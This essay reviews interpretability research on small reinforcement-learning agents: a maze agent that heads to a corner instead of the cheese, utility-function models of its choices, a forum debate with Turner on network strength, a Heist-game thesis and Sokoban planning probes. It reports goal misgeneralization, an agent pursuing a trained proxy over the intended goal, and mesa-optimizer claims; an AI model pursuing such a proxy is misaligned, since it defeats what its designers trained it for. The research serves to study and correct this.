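| Corridor that doubles back (four squares right, two up, four left) | 10 | 2 | 5.99 | 84% |
| Long detour | 20 | 10 | 3.58 | 33% |

The cheese looks five times as close in the second maze as in the first, but the agent is no more inclined to go to it. The formula contains only numbers of steps, so once these are fixed, nothing else about the layout can affect the choice.

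This single-goal explanation fits two of the team's results. It implies that the mouse is less likely to take the cheese when the path to it is longer, which the maze edits confirmed. It also implies that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is farther from the decision square. The regression results are consistent with this, although the team had used shard theory to predict the opposite.

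A utility function this simple probably doesn't explain the behaviour. Peli and Turner argued that the effect of visual (straight-line) distance to the cheese seems to rule it out, but the evidence for that effect is weak. The cheese's visual distance from the corner provides a better argument. One of their regressions included the path lengths from the decision square to the cheese and from the cheese to the corner. Together these determine the path length from the decision square to the corner, so the regression accounts for both distances in the formula. If the formula were right, the cheese's visual distance from the corner should have made no further difference, but its coefficient was −2.181, the largest of the four in magnitude. The regression isn't conclusive, because it assumes linear, additive effects and leaves out maze size, but the team's hand edits also suggested that this distance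 matters.

The single-goal model has the same form as the two-shard model, in which the log-odds equal a cheese score minus a corner score, but each of its scores depends only on the number of steps. The team reported a roughly additive response to editing both signals at once, which would therefore fit either account. The disagreement is over whether similarity to past rewarded situations describes the scores better than a set of fixed values does.

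### A less simple utility function

Peli and Turner also proposed a stronger rival to their own theory. In it, the agent receives some value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right. Being on the cheese square adds a constant bonus. The agent discounts the future, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. One way to write this is

$$U = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\left(\frac{1}{1 + D_t} + b\,c_t\right),$$

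where $D_t$ is the agent's distance from the top-right corner at time $t$, $b$ is the bonus, and $c_t$ is 1 when the agent is on the cheese and 0 otherwise. To explain the effect of the cheese's visual distance from the corner, $D_t$ has to be a straight-line distance.

Suppose $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner is 20, and we ignore what the agent earns on the way. Settling in the corner is worth 0.95²⁰ × 1 ÷ 0.05, or 7.17. If the cheese is four squares from the corner in a straight line, each turn on the cheese earns 0.5 + 0.2, and settling on it is worth 8.38. If that distance is 14 squares, settling on the cheese is worth only 6.79. The agent therefore goes to the cheese in the first case and the corner in the second, even though the path lengths are the same in both.

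This result depends on the agent not knowing that the cheese ends the episode. If it knew, it would expect to earn the 0.7 only once. That is worth 0.42 after discounting, so it would avoid the cheese unless the bonus were much larger.

This function uses one set of values to reproduce the two effects for which the team had strong evidence. Peli and Turner were somewhat sceptical that such models would fit the data but said they deserved a fair test. They had not tested this one when they proposed it, and the team's later 2023 paper doesn't address it.

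This would be easy to test. Someone could tune $b$, $\gamma$ and the sharpness of the choice on 80% of the mazes, predict the rest, and compare the result with the 82.4% accuracy of the three-feature regression. The regression has four adjustable numbers and the utility function only three, so a similar accuracy would favour the utility function. Because its designers already knew the main results, a fair test should also use new mazes and measure more than the choice at the fork. For example, a mouse that earned value from being near the corner might stop in a nearby dead end if it had to backtrack a long way to reach the corner. The existing vector fields could be used to check whether the mouse gets stuck where the function implies it should.

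### Priorities that change on the way

Peli and Turner weakly suspected that no utility function of this kind would fit, because the mouse's priorities within a single maze might change as it moves. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. For example, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it plans at noon to finish a walk but plans at one o'clock to abandon it, having learned nothing new in between.

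The suspicion comes from the supposed effect of visual distance. Suppose the cheese is three squares from the decision square in a straight line, but the corridor to it loops out to a point nine squares away before returning. If the cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close, the mouse may set off towards it and then stop pursuing it halfway round the loop.

An agent with fixed values and a constant discount would never do this. If it prefers the cheese at the fork, then

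$$V_c\,\gamma^{d_c} > V_k\,\gamma^{d_k}.$$

After one step along the cheese branch, the cheese is a step nearer and the corner a step farther, so the agent prefers the cheese more strongly than before. An agent that sets out for the corner likewise prefers the corner more strongly after each step. Either agent may choose differently in different mazes, but it has no reason to turn back partway through one.

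Statistics from decision squares can't show which kind of agent the mouse is, because they cover only one square in each maze. One agent might set a value for the cheese based on the layout of the whole maze and keep it, while another revises the value at every step. If both assign the same value at the decision square, they will produce identical statistics there, however much they differ later. Peli and Turner make this point themselves and suggest vector fields, which cover every square, as better evidence.

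In some mazes, the known vector fields show the mouse settling at neither target, perhaps because it sets off for one place and turns round a step later. An agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner alone would not get stuck like this. But the mouse might also be responding to a third target or misjudging which way a corridor leads, so these cases only hint that its priorities change. To check, one could take each maze where the most probable move at the fork leads towards the cheese, follow the arrows along that branch, and record where and how often they reverse before the cheese. If reversals clustered where the corridor leads away from the cheese, that would support both the visual-distance effect and the suspicion that the mouse's priorities change.

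Inconsistent behaviour would still be weaker evidence for shards than it seems, because a network with one stable goal could also turn back if it estimated path lengths poorly from the picture and its estimates changed along the way.

### Is the network too weak to tell us anything?

A reader who commented on Peli and Turner's study found it interesting but thought the network too weak to support many conclusions about smarter agents. The reader asked whether a larger network with a different design could learn an explicit algorithm for finding shortest paths, such as Dijkstra's algorithm or A\*. The reader thought such a network would be better at getting the cheese and that its performance might improve suddenly. The reader also predicted that as agents perform better, describing them just as cheese-finders would become both simpler and more accurate than describing their shards, and that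 this would happen at or below human-level ability.

Turner replied that the network is strong for its task. It reaches the cheese in nearly every training episode, and it is at least four times larger than it needs to be. Langosco and colleagues trained a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer, and so about a sixteenth of the weights in most of its convolutions, that also learned to get the cheese every time. Turner noted that even the 15×15 network sometimes misses the cheese. He had not thought the network weak when he first saw its videos and training curves, and he doubted that others would have called it weak in advance.

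He also rejected the contrast between shards and reasoning about consequences, since an agent made of shards can choose actions by modelling their results. In his view, such an agent lacks a fairly clean search procedure that optimises the same objective in every situation. He thought shards described even GPT-4 and humans better than a single objective did, and offered to bet on it.

The reader then named a stronger learner, DreamerV3. It consists of a world model, which learns to predict the environment, a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the actions. The actor works from the world model's internal state, and the agent doesn't search through possible futures when it acts. The reader expected DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, to learn faster and to reach the cheese in more than 69% of test mazes, the team's figure for the 5×5 network at the time. They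 stated their expectations as follows:

| DreamerV3 reaches the cheese in | Reader | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of test mazes | Even odds | Somewhat surprised |
| More than 99% of test mazes | About 20% | Very surprised |

Turner never gave numerical odds. He told the reader that he didn't know the algorithm and would read about it if they disagreed enough to bet. He agreed that it would probably learn faster, and thought there was a good chance that retargeting would work on it too. The reader offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, and pointed out that the code for both the learner and the maze was public. The discussion ends without a bet or a result, and no later result seems to be public.

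Another reader blamed the simplicity of the training task more than the size of the network. The first reader then predicted that even a slight change to the training would produce a pure cheese-finder, and so the behaviour Peli and Turner had analysed occurred only under narrow, artificial conditions. As a test, the reader guessed that the 15×15 network reached the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner called this a nice prediction and pointed to the published graph, but he expected the behaviour to survive many slight changes. Later evidence partly supports both of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, fairly rare mazes with the cheese away from the corner were enough to produce a cheese-seeker, but how rare they could be depended on the training method.

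The argument about strength conflates two abilities, finding a route and picking a destination. The 5×5 network finds routes well. When it misses the cheese, it has usually gone somewhere else, often along a long and winding path. Training would give a stronger learner no more guidance about the destination, because a policy that seeks cheese everywhere has almost no advantage in training. If DreamerV3 did better, it would probably be because its design favours different solutions to the same problem.

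That would be awkward for one of shard theory's bolder claims, that an agent's values depend fairly little on its architecture. Suppose DreamerV3 reached the cheese in 99% of test mazes and the original network in 71%, after the same rewards in the same mazes. The history of reward would then explain much less about the resulting influences than shard theorists hope. Turner thought the experiment interesting but doubted it mattered much for shard theory as applied to large language models. He argued that these models often use PPO or something similar and improve mainly through more data and parameters.

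### An agent with several targets

The maze has only one object to pursue, so it can't show whether a network with several goals would keep a separate mechanism for each. The Cape Town thesis on the Heist agent, which collects three keys before taking a gem, studied this question directly. It used a network with five convolutional layers instead of 15, trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

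To compare how the network represents the keys and the gem, the author recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze and replayed it with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, whereas different channels should have responded if the network had a blue-key channel and a gem channel. The channels' average activation followed a similar curve along the walk for each object, though at different levels. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

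The thesis explains the levels by spatial gating. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero in each part once the agent has collected the object there. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. The author then set the activations to zero over three arms of a cross-shaped maze, without changing the walls, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough for this effect.

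This counts against a literal picture in which each goal has its own piece of the network that competes with the others. The Heist network seems to use shared machinery to mark where to go next, regardless of what is there. When there is only one thing to find, such machinery may look like a cheese-tracking channel. Shard theorists never said that shards must occupy separate channels, so this doesn't refute the theory, but the eleven channels support it less than they seemed to.

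The agent's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a single goal. When the author removed the locks so that the agent could go straight to the gem, it still usually collected the keys first, in the order that training had required. An agent that only wanted the gem quickly would have ignored the keys. The trained agent's preference for the blue key looks like an influence that past reward formed and that persists where it no longer helps, as one would expect from shard theory. The thesis covers only one game and one small network, and most of its results come from a single point in training, so the gating may not be typical.

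### Networks that plan

Studies of networks that play Sokoban are relevant to the expectation that a better network would learn something like search. These studies use a network called a DRC, which was designed for reinforcement learning without a world model. Unlike the maze network, it has memory and processes each observation several times before acting.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the activations at each square whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improve if the agent has extra time before its first move. To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk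 a short way or a long way, and edited the activations to mark the long way. The agent then took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level. On a standard measure of accuracy, its plan improves by about 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, and by 0.60 points per step at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so it seems to circle to gain time to plan. But they found no sign that the agent compares the values of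 several complete plans and picks the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this way.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found a form of competition inside the same kind of network. When a box has two equally good routes, both appear in the activations at first. Each inhibits the other, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for the inhibition, both routes stayed active. This is the closest thing in any of these studies to influences competing for control. But both routes lead to the same result, so competition inside a network doesn't prove that it has several goals.

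The paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. If so, reinforcement learning can produce agents much closer to the reader's picture than the maze network is. Turner had accepted that this could happen if the architecture changed enough, and an agent that plans could still have shards that influence its plans. Experiments in Sokoban can't show which view is right, because its levels always reward the same thing and never separate the intended goal from a proxy such as a corner.

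In Sokoban each step costs the agent 0.1 in reward, so a correct internal value for a route should fall as the route gets longer. The agent's activations don't show this. The agent usually prefers shorter routes because they join up sooner and then suppress the alternatives, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could fit a discount factor to it fairly well, although the network contains no such quantity. A discounted utility function might likewise fit the maze data without describing anything inside the maze network.

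Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual convolutional network, the same broad type as the maze network. Probes could test whether the maze network also marks routes, and whether it marks one or two when the cheese and the corner lie on different branches. The direction channels from *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* allow a similar check. If the channels for both branches are active at a decision square, and the stronger total decides the move, the two pulls still compete at the end of the network. If only one branch's channels are active, the destination was settled in an earlier layer.

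A more ambitious experiment would train a DRC on the mazes with cheese only in the top-right 5×5 region. Its planned routes should be easy to read, so researchers could see whether it plans a path to the cheese, a path to the corner or both, and whether the plan changes as the mouse moves.
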